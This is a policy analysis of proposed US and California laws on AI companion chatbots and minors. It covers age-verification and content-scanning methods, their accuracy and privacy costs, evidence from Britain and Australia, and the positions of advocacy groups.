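The April text removes most of this problem. An assistant that explains algebra and does not simulate a relationship is not an AI companion, so the student could use it without an account or an age check. She would see notices that she was talking to a machine and that it did not offer professional services. A tutor with a name, a cartoon face and an affectionate manner might still count as an AI companion.

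General assistants are harder to classify. The new definition is wider than the old one in that it no longer depends on what a chatbot is designed for. Suppose the student tells ChatGPT that she is failing algebra and feels worthless, and it consoles her. That exchange involves an emotional disclosure, but whether it would make ChatGPT a companion depends partly on whether "sustained" applies only to "interpersonal relationship" or also to "emotional interaction", and the definition can be read both ways. The ban also applies to the whole chatbot, so if ChatGPT counted as a companion because of how it responds to lonely users, a minor who only wanted help with quadratic equations would lose access too, unless OpenAI made a version for minors without the features that made it a companion.

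This problem is hard to fix by rewording the definition. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for homework, and by his father's account it later became his confidant. If the definition clearly excluded every homework assistant, it would not cover ChatGPT, the product at the centre of the case that helped to inspire the bill. But clearly including ChatGPT would take it away from students who never confide in it.

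The sponsors have responded that the bill is narrow. According to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, Hawley told the committee that it was a "targeted, tailored effort" and did not ban chatbots altogether. He said companies could still offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure, and that he had sometimes thought the bill should go "a lot broader". Blumenthal warned colleagues that they would "hear a lot about the First Amendment" from companies trying to weaken the bill. His remarks, which his office published with *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved by Senate Judiciary*, did not address how far the definition extends.

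Some of the bill's supporters have described it more broadly than Hawley did. In her office's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), Foushee said that minors "should not be able to interact with AI chatbots," although the summary beneath her statement refers only to companions. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) was still quoting the old definition after the committee vote, in *Victory! The GUARD Act Advances Out of Committee*. Either document could have given readers the impression that EFF's algebra example still applied.

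Hawley's account of the amended bill is more accurate for a plain homework tool. EFF has largely conceded this, writing that the change addressed some of its broadest concerns, but it still thinks a customer-service chatbot that sympathises with an angry customer might count as a companion. The bill's exemption for narrow services would protect many such chatbots. But it may not cover a shop's chatbot that runs on a general model and will write a poem if a customer asks, because the exemption requires a chatbot to be "unable" to leave its subject.

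EFF's remaining case is mainly about people who want to use companions, such as an isolated teenager who practises conversation with one, or a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. EFF says such families would face intrusive age checks. The amended bill goes further for children, forbidding minors to use companions even if their parents approve. The technology think tank ITIF makes this its main complaint in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026). It argues that a blanket ban ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and that Congress should strengthen parental controls instead.

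### Bills without an explicit age check

Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed something close to that on 28 April 2026, two days before the committee voted on the GUARD Act. Under their bill, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account" that a parent controls. Teenagers would need a parent's consent, and the parent could also set up a family account for them.

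The parent could limit the child's time on the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it, and read a full record of the child's conversations with it. Companies would have to make the most protective settings the default and could not use minors' data to target advertising at them. In August the Senate Commerce Committee said the bill would also direct companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from giving minors obscene material or materially assisting suicide (*Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*).

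The April text states that it does not require companies to verify ages or collect age data they do not already collect. A company has duties only towards users it "knows" to be minors, but this includes knowledge that is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Enforcers would ask whether a reasonable person would have known. For example, a company could not safely claim ignorance if a user kept mentioning her ninth-grade teacher.

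Checking everyone's age might be the simplest protection against such a claim. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, goes further in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, saying the bill would require adults to surrender identifying information to prove that they are not minors. The April text does not support the claim that this would be required. The liability it creates does make age checks more likely, though less so than if the bill punished every failure to spot a minor.

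EFF opposes this bill too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, called it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how teenagers use AI. The 16-year-old with an algebra question could use a purely educational tool, which would be exempt, but a company that knew her age would have to ask a parent before giving her an account on a general assistant. If the parent chose a family account, the parent could read everything she wrote. A group that backs a bill without mandatory age checks can therefore still disagree with EFF.

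The bill covers only services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot, so it might not cover a chatbot inside a social network, which exists mainly for something else. This gap matters to campaigners on the other side of the argument.

The Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act unanimously on 5 August, along with other children's safety bills (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Like the GUARD Act, it then went to the full Senate.

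California had faced the same choice a year earlier. Its legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025, and that October Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the product had guardrails. These had to keep it from encouraging self-harm, eating disorders or illegal activity, from engaging in sexual exchanges and from giving mental health advice, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). A company could have complied without checking ages by applying the guardrails to every user. But a company that wanted to keep selling erotic role play to adults would have needed a way to tell them from minors, so the risk of liability would likely have led companies with adult products to check ages.

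SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. It adds duties towards users whom the company knows to be minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours to take a break and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. The law doesn't require age checks, and because the extra duties apply only to known minors, it gives companies little reason to find out which users are minors and perhaps some reason not to.

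Of the four bills, only the GUARD Act requires age checks outright. The amendment changed which services must run them but kept the requirement.

### Which groups have endorsed which bills

The endorsements don't split neatly between AI safety groups and child-safety groups. The table below shows seven organisations' records on the two federal bills and AB 1064. "Not established" means the group may or may not have taken a position.

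| Group | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | No public position found | Supports | Supported |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | No public position found | Supports | Not established |
| Future of Life Institute | No public position found | Not on the committee's list of supporters | Not established |
| CAIS Action Fund | No public position found | Not on the committee's list of supporters | Not established |
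| Fairplay | Welcomed it in October 2025 but asked for changes, including to its age-verification language | Not on the committee's list of supporters | Not established |
| Common Sense Media | Not established | Not on the committee's list of supporters | Sponsored it |
| National Center on Sexual Exploitation | Supports | Supports | Not established |

Encode joined the coalition behind AB 1064, and its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, said AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026) includes signed statements from Encode and ARI. Brad Carson of ARI praised the bill for giving parents "meaningful tools" and limiting risky design features. Sunny Gandhi of Encode called it "a smart, bipartisan step forward". Neither mentioned age checks.

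We found no such statement from an AI safety group for the GUARD Act, but this is only limited evidence that none supports it. When the Tech Oversight Project (2026) endorsed the bill, it said that more than 60 organisations supported it but did not name them, so one or more AI safety groups could be among them. A group may also support the bill without saying so because it has a small staff and other priorities. Still, it would be wrong to assume that Encode or ARI backs the bill just because a partner such as NCOSE does.

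The chatbot bills that Encode and ARI have endorsed so far do not require an age check outright. This may be deliberate, or, at least with the CHATBOT Act, the groups may have wanted to support Cruz because he chairs the Commerce Committee and they will have to deal with him on preemption. But if AI safety groups endorsed chatbot bills only to please sponsors, more of them would probably have endorsed the GUARD Act, since its sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, also sponsor the bill to test advanced AI for loss of control.

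In July 2026, FLI published its own model bill for state legislatures, the *Safe AI for Kids Act*. FLI presents it as a set of basic standards for how companies design, test and deploy chatbots that children use. Like AI safety groups' proposals on catastrophic risk, the bill emphasizes testing before deployment.

Child-safety groups also disagree about the GUARD Act. NCOSE wants minors kept away from AI companions altogether and has praised the bill's "sharp teeth". Fairplay was more cautious. On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, Fairplay and seven other organisations, including the Consumer Federation of America and the Tech Justice Law Project, jointly issued *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025). They said they were "encouraged" and asked for three changes.

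They wanted a stronger definition of AI companions, to protect users from more of the chatbots now causing harm. They also wanted Congress to forbid features that keep young people talking at the expense of their wellbeing, which they called the most effective approach. They wanted the age-verification language "more effectively tailored" to keeping dangerous features away from minors.

Together, these requests would cover more chatbots but apply the age checks to particular features. The 16-year-old could then keep using her general assistant for algebra and lose only the features that imitate a friend, and an adult who never used those features might not have to prove their age.

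Hawley's amendment partly met the third request by confining age checks to companions, but it did not add a ban on features that maximise engagement. One of the eight signatories, the Young People's Alliance, was satisfied enough to praise the bill's "strong protections" when Foushee and Moore introduced it in the House. An AI safety group could also ask for narrower age checks without breaking with the child-safety side, because part of that side, including Fairplay, has already asked for them.

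The endorsements of the CHATBOT Act may cause more friction within the alliance. Shortly before the committee voted on the GUARD Act, Matthew and Maria Raine, Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another mother who says a chatbot harmed her child, sent the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees a letter that hundreds of others also signed. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that they contrasted the GUARD Act with proposals for "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support" and proposals that put most of the burden on children and parents. They did not name the CHATBOT Act, but Cruz and Schatz had introduced it that week, it relies on parents, and OpenAI had welcomed it.

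By June, Encode and ARI, two of the AI safety groups closest to the bereaved parents, had endorsed it, though those parents seem to regard it as too weak. This need not cause a quarrel, since NCOSE supports both bills and Congress could pass both. But if Senate leaders take up only one, Encode and ARI will have to decide whether to support the parents' preferred bill, which would require an age check for every adult who uses an AI companion.

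## How do age and identity checks work, and what do they cost users?

How much privacy adults give up in an age check depends on the method the company uses. Some methods require them to send a copy of their passport to a firm they have never heard of, while others can confirm to a website that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. The GUARD Act would accept several methods, so AI companies and their contractors would largely decide which to use.

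*Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 publications on children's age checks and divides each check into four parts: the evidence a user supplies, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about the user's age, and the decision a service makes based on that claim. Different organisations often handle different parts. For example, a chatbot company might receive only the words "over 18" from a contractor that has seen the user's face and driving licence.

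### Uploading an ID

In the most familiar method, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, which a face-recognition program compares with the photograph on the document, because otherwise a teenager could use a parent's licence. If the faces match and the user is old enough, the verification firm tells the website to let her in.

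*Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (Liu and Scheffler, 2026) counts 25 US states that required pornography sites to check ages as of January 2026. Sixteen of these states' laws accept traditional ID documents, while only three mention financial documents. Many also allow any commercially reasonable method, which could include face scans.

The verification firm learns the user's name, face and document number, usually her address, and often which website she wants to visit. The website may receive only the result. Eighteen of the state laws forbid companies from keeping personal information after the check, and five forbid them from keeping it at any time. Virginia's law has no privacy rule.

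These rules matter because companies have lost ID images. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's system and might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal decisions about their age. Earlier that year Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, lost about 13,000 selfies and ID photos users had submitted to prove who they were.

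Discord's breach involved a small share of its users, but it shows a weakness that a promise to delete data doesn't fix. An automated check can discard an image within seconds, but when it gets someone's age wrong, a human reviewer may have to look at that person's documents, which are then held in a support queue. Adults the software misjudges therefore face the greatest risk of having their data exposed.

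A teenager can evade an ID check by having an older friend pose for the selfie, or by combining a forged document with a deepfake. Using a virtual private network (VPN) is usually easier. It routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, so she appears to be in a place where the law doesn't apply.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs no document. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes four steps. Software finds the face in the camera image, then checks that a living person is in front of the camera, not a photograph or a replayed video. A model trained on faces of known age estimates how old the person is. Finally, the service compares the estimate with a threshold and either admits the user or asks for stronger evidence.

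Facial age estimation needs only one image and no name, whereas face recognition compares two images to check whether they show the same person. The company can delete the image as soon as it has an estimate, and many vendors promise to do so. Users have no practical way to confirm the deletion, but a leaked selfie without a name or document number is less useful to a thief than a leaked passport.

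The best public evidence on how accurately software estimates age from a face comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested companies' algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On a set of visa photos that NIST had also used in 2014, the best algorithm's average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in the earlier test.

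With an error of about three years, an age estimate can't reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services therefore set a "challenge age" well above the legal limit, much as a shop might ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol. Rijo reports that 25 has become the standard challenge age for a legal limit of 18.

### How many adults would have to show ID?

Suppose a company must keep 17-year-olds away from its AI companions and sets the challenge age at 25, so anyone who is estimated to be younger must show ID. It uses an algorithm from Regula that was among the most accurate in NIST's August 2025 results. On clear photographs taken in immigration offices, the algorithm estimated that 2.4% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older. At that rate, 24 in every 1,000 17-year-olds would get in without showing ID.

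The same threshold catches many adults. The table below shows Hanaoka and colleagues' results for this algorithm as numbers of people, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Actual age | Adults per 1,000 who would have to show further evidence |
|---|---|
| 18 | 960 |
| 21 | 815 |
| 24 | 505 |
| 27 | 195 |
| 30 | 55 |
| 34 | 7 |

The total depends on the ages of the people who use the service. For 1,000 adults spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 71, Hanaoka and colleagues put it at 126. But people who use AI companions may be much younger. Averaging the rates for each year of age gives about 390 if the 1,000 adults are spread evenly between 18 and 34, and about 780 if they are spread evenly between 18 and 24. All of these people are old enough to use the service, but most would have to show an ID or find some other proof of age.

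If the company raised the challenge age to 28, the number of 17-year-olds getting through would fall from 24 per 1,000 to 5, but the number of adults challenged in the wider age group would rise from 126 to 190. A better algorithm can improve both figures, but with any one algorithm the company must accept more of one error to get less of the other.

These figures probably overstate how well the technology works, because few people photograph themselves at home as carefully as an immigration officer would. NIST's border photographs, which officials take with a webcam, are more like the pictures a user would take with a laptop. On the border photographs, the Regula algorithm would have admitted about 67 of every 1,000 17-year-olds.

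The averages also hide large differences between groups. On the office photographs, the algorithm admitted about 9% of 17-year-old women born in West Africa and none of the 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. It would also have wrongly challenged 56% of 25-year-old men born in East Asia, but only 24% of 25-year-old women born in West Africa. Some groups of children therefore get less protection, and some groups of adults have to hand over ID more often. Weaker algorithms did much worse, including one that put 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa at 25 or older.

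Newer algorithms have narrowed these gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, the lowest rate of wrongly admitted minors at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. This figure may not be directly comparable with the 2.4% above, but it doesn't suggest that a wide buffer is no longer needed.

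NIST did not test whether people could fool the software on purpose. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (McIlroy-Young, 2025) argues that this would be easy. Ordinary webcams do not prove that an image is genuine, so a teenager could make a computer accept a deepfake or a video-game character as its camera feed. Phones are harder to fool in this way. McIlroy-Young also expects poorer users to fail more often because they have worse cameras and lighting.

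His paper reports no new experiments. He argues from the record of similar systems, such as software that watches students during exams. NIST's results support him on demographic bias and poor-quality images, though they also show that the best algorithms are much less biased than the worst. Digital-rights groups may not like his alternative, since he compares face scans unfavourably with government ID.

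### Inferring age from behaviour

A company can also use a model to estimate a user's age from data it already has, such as how long she has had the account, when she is active, which topics she raises and how she writes. If the model classifies her as probably a minor, the company applies its settings for children, and she can appeal by sending a selfie or an ID. OpenAI began doing this in ChatGPT in January 2026.

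The method's main attraction is that most adults don't notice it. Unless a user appeals, the company doesn't need a new document and no outside firm has to learn anything about them. But the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour, which on a chatbot can include private conversations. It also creates a new piece of information about each user, an age estimate, which it may keep and update for as long as the account exists.

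It is hard to judge how well this works because NIST tests only faces, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies disclose about their errors. A chatbot company has more evidence than most, because people often mention their school or their children. But a new account provides little evidence, and a teenager can use a parent's account or avoid saying anything childish. The model will also misclassify some adults as minors, such as a teacher who asks for help with ninth-grade homework every evening.

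### An age signal from the device

A government can ask the company that makes a phone or computer to check the user's age once, instead of asking every website to do it. California chose this approach in AB 1043, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027.

When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask the account holder (normally a parent, for a child's phone) for the user's age or date of birth. It then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. When the user downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request the bracket. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, so the developer can't claim not to know it under other laws that protect users known to be minors, such as California's SB 243.

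The operating-system company learns the user's date of birth, if the account holder gives one, and each app learns only the user's age bracket. This reveals much less than an ID check does, but an app that sees a user move from one bracket to the next can work out roughly when her birthday is. Every app also gets a reliable way to tell which users are children, and some developers might misuse it.

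AB 1043 relies on self-declared ages and does not require proof, though a parent can enter a child's age and the child can't easily change it later. A teenager who sets up his own device can lie about his age, and one who borrows an adult's device will appear to be an adult. The GUARD Act accepts age information from an operating system only if that system has checked an ID, so AB 1043's age signal would not qualify. Ma and colleagues note that Texas has passed a stricter law, which requires app stores to verify ages and obtain parents' consent.

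Open-source developers object to AB 1043 because it covers anyone who develops or controls an operating system for a general-purpose computer. Apple and Google already run accounts for their users, but a version of Linux may be the work of a few volunteers with no company, lawyers or list of who has installed it. The law's definition of an app store also seems broad enough to cover the free libraries from which Linux users download software. Thousands of small programs, such as calculators and text editors, might then have to request a user's age even though they have no use for it.

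They also point out that anyone may lawfully change open-source software. If a Linux project added a question about age, a user could remove it and share the altered version. Many fear that once every operating system has a place to record age, a later law will require evidence of the user's age.

These objections vary in strength. Adding a question to an installation program takes little work, and AB 1043 protects a provider that makes a good-faith effort from liability for an incorrect signal. But that protection doesn't clearly help a project that can't send a signal at all, and fines of up to $2,500 for each affected child, or $7,500 for an intentional violation, could ruin a volunteer. Few children use such projects, so exempting non-commercial operating systems would probably weaken the law only slightly, although a determined teenager could exploit the exemption. The fear of stricter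 laws is speculative, but Texas has already passed one for app stores.

### Proving an age without revealing an identity

A more ambitious answer to the privacy problem, from cryptographers, is the anonymous credential, which lets someone prove a fact about herself, such as that she is over 18, without revealing anything else. It relies on a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without showing them the evidence.

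The process starts with an issuer that already knows the user's date of birth, such as the state agency that gave her a driving licence. The agency puts the date, *b*, into a digital credential and adds a digital signature, *s*. Only the agency can create a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the public key it publishes. The user stores *b* and *s* on her phone.

When a user visits a website with an age limit, the site sends her phone a new random number. The phone then produces a proof that it holds a birth date with a valid signature from the issuing agency, and that the date is at least 18 years before today. The website checks the proof with the agency's public key, without receiving the date or the signature. The random number stops anyone from recording an old proof and reusing it.

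A sound system of this kind has three properties:

- An adult with a valid credential can always convince the website.
- Someone without one has only a negligible chance of doing so.
- The website learns nothing except that the statement is true. Mathematicians show this by proving that the website could have generated something indistinguishable from the proof by itself, without the user's data.

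An ordinary digital ID protects users less than a zero-knowledge proof does, even if it shows only their age. The ID's signature is the same string of digits each time, so two websites could compare records and discover that they had the same visitor. A zero-knowledge proof looks different each time. The agency that issued the ID also plays no part in checking the proof, so it doesn't find out which websites the user visits.

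Google released code for such proofs in July 2025, for use with digital IDs in its phone wallet. American lawmakers have been slower to require them. Thirteen of the 25 state laws that Liu and Scheffler reviewed accept digital IDs, but accepting a digital ID does not require a website to use a version that hides the visitor's identity. Florida's law stands out in their comparison because it provides for an anonymous method.

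Anonymity makes cheating harder to detect. If nobody can link one proof to another, nobody can tell whether 1,000 teenagers are using the same adult's credential. Designers can tie the credential to a chip in the owner's phone, require a fingerprint before each proof, or limit the number of proofs. These measures would stop most people from selling access to strangers, but they wouldn't stop an older brother from unlocking his phone and handing it to a younger sibling.

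An anonymous credential prevents the age check from creating a new link between a person and her chats, but it doesn't make her use of the chatbot anonymous. The website can still see her internet address, and a chatbot company that requires an account will usually have her email address and perhaps her credit card details. Her conversations may identify her too.

### What happened in Britain and Australia

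Britain and Australia have imposed age checks on whole populations, which offers better evidence than laboratory tests on how people respond.

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required pornography sites and some other services to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom, the regulator, accepts face scans, photo ID, credit cards and checks through banks or mobile networks, among other methods. It does not accept a user's own statement of their age.

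VPN use rose at once. Proton, which sells a VPN, reported that sign-ups from Britain had increased by more than 1,400%, but this was a brief spike from a low base. Ofcom's more informative estimates put daily users of VPN apps at about 650,000 before the law took effect, more than 1.4 million in mid-August, and about 900,000 in November.

Those numbers don't measure how many of the new users were children. An adult who doesn't want a pornography site's contractor to see his passport has as much reason to use a VPN as a 15-year-old does, so some of the increase reflects adults' dislike of the checks.

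Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, and by March they had blocked more than 300,000 others.

Surveys of children suggest a much smaller change. The online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned children and their parents just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026 (*Early days*, 2026). The share of under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, which eSafety called "modest but statistically significant". More than 80% still used at least one restricted platform, with or without an account, according to Internet Retailing, which gives the sample as 803 children aged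 10 to 15 and their parents. Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban* reports that most used social media as often as before.

The two sets of figures are compatible because one child can have several accounts, some long abandoned, and can open a new one after losing the old. The survey is the better guide to children's access, but it had no comparison group because the law applied to the whole country at once, and children may not have admitted to having accounts. If some began hiding them only after the law took effect, the real fall was even smaller than the survey found.

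Much of the failure seems to come from how companies ran the checks. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) found that some platforms prompted children who had already said they were under 16 to try an age check. Some platforms then let these children repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. SBS's *Australia investigating tech giants over teen social media ban breaches* described the number of face scans allowed as limitless.

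Repeated attempts can make an otherwise accurate test unreliable. If each try admitted 2.4% of 17-year-olds, as in the example above, and the tries were independent, about 22% would get in within ten tries. The true figure would be lower because the same face tends to produce similar errors. But estimates for the same face still vary. When NIST ran algorithms on a 60-second video of one man, his estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and it tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

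The Australian age limit is also harder to enforce than one set at 18. Ofcom has observed that current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old (Rijo). Few 15-year-olds have a driving licence to prove their age instead. The GUARD Act sets its limit at 18, so it would avoid some of this difficulty.

Stricter enforcement might produce better results. In March eSafety said it was moving into "an enforcement stance" and had begun investigating platforms (eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). Its evaluation will follow more than 4,000 children and families over two years. The Australian evidence so far supports the claim that age checks keep some children off a service, but not that they keep most off.

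### How well do the replies answer the objections?

EFF and other digital-rights groups object that age checks expose private data, end anonymity and shut out people who can't pass them. Supporters usually reply that companies can delete the data, that credentials can hide a user's identity, and that the alternative, letting users state their own age, does not work.

Self-declaration is generally a weak check because nothing stops a 12-year-old from typing in an earlier year of birth, which is why Ofcom doesn't accept it. But a stricter check may not work well enough to justify the burden on users. In Australia, about four in five of the under-16s expected to have an account, based on earlier figures, still had one three months later. Self-declaration may also work better when a parent enters the child's age while setting up the child's device. AB 1043 should provide some evidence on that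 from 2027.

Deleting data after a check only partly protects users. Facial age estimation can work without storing anything, and a firm that keeps no ID images can't lose them in a breach. But users must trust that a company they did not choose will delete their data, and the Discord case shows how images can remain in an appeals process. A legal ban on retention protects users more than a company's promise does, especially if it covers contractors and appeals. The GUARD Act lets a company keep data for as long as it needs to "maintain compliance," which is a weaker limit than the rules in most of the states that Liu and Scheffler studied.

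Deleting ID data also does little for anonymity. People who fear being identified have to decide whether to hand over an ID before they can see what happens to it, and deletion doesn't help those who leave at that point.

Anonymous credentials answer this objection much better in principle. The mathematics is sound, and a well-designed system would let an adult prove her age without telling the website who she is or telling the government which sites she has visited. There is less evidence that companies would use such systems. Most existing laws don't require them, and companies can more easily buy an ID-upload system from a contractor. A legislator who answers the objection this way should therefore write a requirement for anonymous credentials into the bill.

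No reply fully answers the objection that age checks exclude some adults. An anonymous credential still requires an official document and usually a recent phone. In the worked example, about 390 of 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 would need further proof of their age. If one in 20 of those 390 had no suitable document, about 20 would lose access to a lawful service. A company could reduce that number by accepting bank or mobile-network records, but people without ID often lack those too.

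Users who are wrongly refused also have little recourse. Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 52 discussed rights and access, but the literature rarely identified who was responsible when a system wrongly shut out a child, or how the child could challenge the decision. Both the verification firm and the website can deny responsibility, the firm by saying it only supplied an estimate and the website by saying it only followed the result.

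## Which child-safety partners want content scanning, and what does it involve?

Content scanning examines what users write, send or store, whereas age checks try to establish who they are. The Heat Initiative has asked for scanning more clearly than any other group that has campaigned with AI safety advocates. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) and others have mainly sought a right to sue companies that host abuse images. Digital-rights groups fear that such lawsuits would push companies into scanning anyway.

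### Matching and classifiers

Matching finds copies of images that someone has already identified as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, keeps a database of known images. Software reduces each known image to a short code called a hash. When a user uploads a photo, the company computes its hash and compares it with the hashes of known images. Small changes to a picture, such as resizing, usually don't prevent a match.

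Matching can't find a new image, because it isn't on the list yet. Users also have to trust whoever controls the list, since the same software could search for a banned political leaflet.

A classifier is a model trained on examples to estimate whether material is abusive or dangerous. It scores each item, and the company flags everything above a threshold. Classifiers can find new images and assess text, such as an adult's attempts to win a child's trust or a user's plans for suicide, but they also make more mistakes. For example, a classifier might flag a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath or a teenager's joke about dying of embarrassment.

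### One billion messages

Suppose people send one billion messages through a service, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are abusive. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent messages produces 999,999 false alarms. Even if it also catches every abusive message, about 99.9% of its flags are wrong.

The false alarms far outnumber the correct flags because there are almost a million innocent messages for every abusive one. The table shows how far the error rate would have to fall, still assuming that the software misses nothing.

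| Innocent messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999,999 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

A company can have employees check the flags before it reports anyone. At 30 seconds per flag, checking those in the first row would take about 8,300 hours. The checks would spare most innocent people a police inquiry, but strangers would still have read almost a million private messages.

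These rates are only illustrative. Matching against a well-kept list can have a far lower error rate than a classifier, and a company can wait for several matches on one account before acting. So the example is a stronger argument against running classifiers on everyone's messages than against matching.

### Scanning on the user's device

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. The company carrying it has only scrambled text, so it can't scan the message on its servers. It could instead use client-side scanning, also called on-device scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks each message before it is encrypted.

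On-device scanning leaves the encryption intact. But people use encrypted messaging so that nobody else can examine what they send, and scanning defeats that purpose if the phone reports what it finds. Once the software is on every phone, a government could also press the company to search for other things.

In 2021 Apple announced a version of this, a system to look for suspected abuse images among photos that users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. A user's device would have compared images with databases of known CSAM. Human reviewers would have confirmed each finding before Apple reported it, according to Cult of Mac. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection welcomed the plan. Apple dropped it in late 2022, saying that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data".

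Apple didn't strictly need on-device scanning to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Parsons points out in *The Problems and Complications of Apple Monitoring for Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the company could already read much of what users kept in iCloud, including photos, but had not run automated CSAM detection on those photos.

### Which groups have asked for it

Sarah Gardner, chief executive of the Heat Initiative, wrote to Apple in August 2023 asking it to honour its "original intention" and to "detect, report, and remove" abuse images and videos from iCloud (Gardner (2023)). When Apple declined, the group launched a campaign that AppleInsider described as costing several million dollars. The group was still pressing Apple in 2026, after John Ternus became the company's chief executive, according to UltraViolet's *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling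 the Spread*.

Gardner's demand was about stored files and did not mention messages. Apple could have met much of it by scanning files on its own servers, though its "original intention" involved users' devices.

The Heat Initiative is also part of the campaign against preemption. It supported the bereaved parents' protest at the National Gallery in December 2025, where Gardner said states deserved applause for protecting children (BriefGlance's *Parents vs. Preemption* (2025)).

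The evidence of NCOSE's position on scanning is less direct. *The Threat to Erase State AI & Online Safety Laws is Imminent*, its appeal against preemption that month, does not mention scanning. In June 2026 NCOSE joined the Heat Initiative and more than 100 other organisations in urging Congress to pass the STOP CSAM Act (ChildFund's *End OSEAC Coalition Urges Congress to Pass the Stop CSAM Act* (2026)). Their letter, from the End OSEAC Coalition, asks for a right for victims to sue, more detailed reports to NCMEC and annual disclosures by companies. It does not ask Congress to make companies scan.

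Thorn, a non-profit that develops software to detect abuse material, signed the same letter. It would probably gain customers if more companies scanned. In its explanation, Thorn (2026) gives much the same reasons as the letter and takes no position on compulsory scanning or preemption. Thorn therefore seems less involved with AI safety advocates than the Heat Initiative or NCOSE is.

No AI safety group signed the June letter, and none appears to have published a position on scanning private messages. The nearest thing is a letter of 5 March 2026 that Tech Oversight (2026) published, opposing a House package of children's online safety bills. Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI signed it, as did the Heat Initiative and NCOSE. One sentence complains that provisions which "claim to enhance encryption" would give companies a "damaging new affirmative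 defense" at the expense of abuse survivors. (An affirmative defence is a justification that a company must prove in court.)

Three AI safety groups have objected, in a letter they signed, to a legal protection connected with encryption. Their signatures are weak evidence of their views on scanning. The letter is mostly about the duty of care and state laws, and Demand Progress, which has campaigned against government spying, also signed it. Encode lists the erosion of "individual liberty" among the dangers of AI. But a critic could fairly quote the objection against any signatory, and a group that disagreed with it would have had to say so at the time.

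### The STOP CSAM Act

Senators Hawley and Durbin want Congress to pass the STOP CSAM Act as part of the defence bill. Existing law requires online services to report apparent CSAM once they know about it, EFF notes. The Act would let victims sue services that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host such material, or that promote or assist child sexual exploitation. A victim could claim $300,000 without proving the size of the loss, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), which describes the text released in June.

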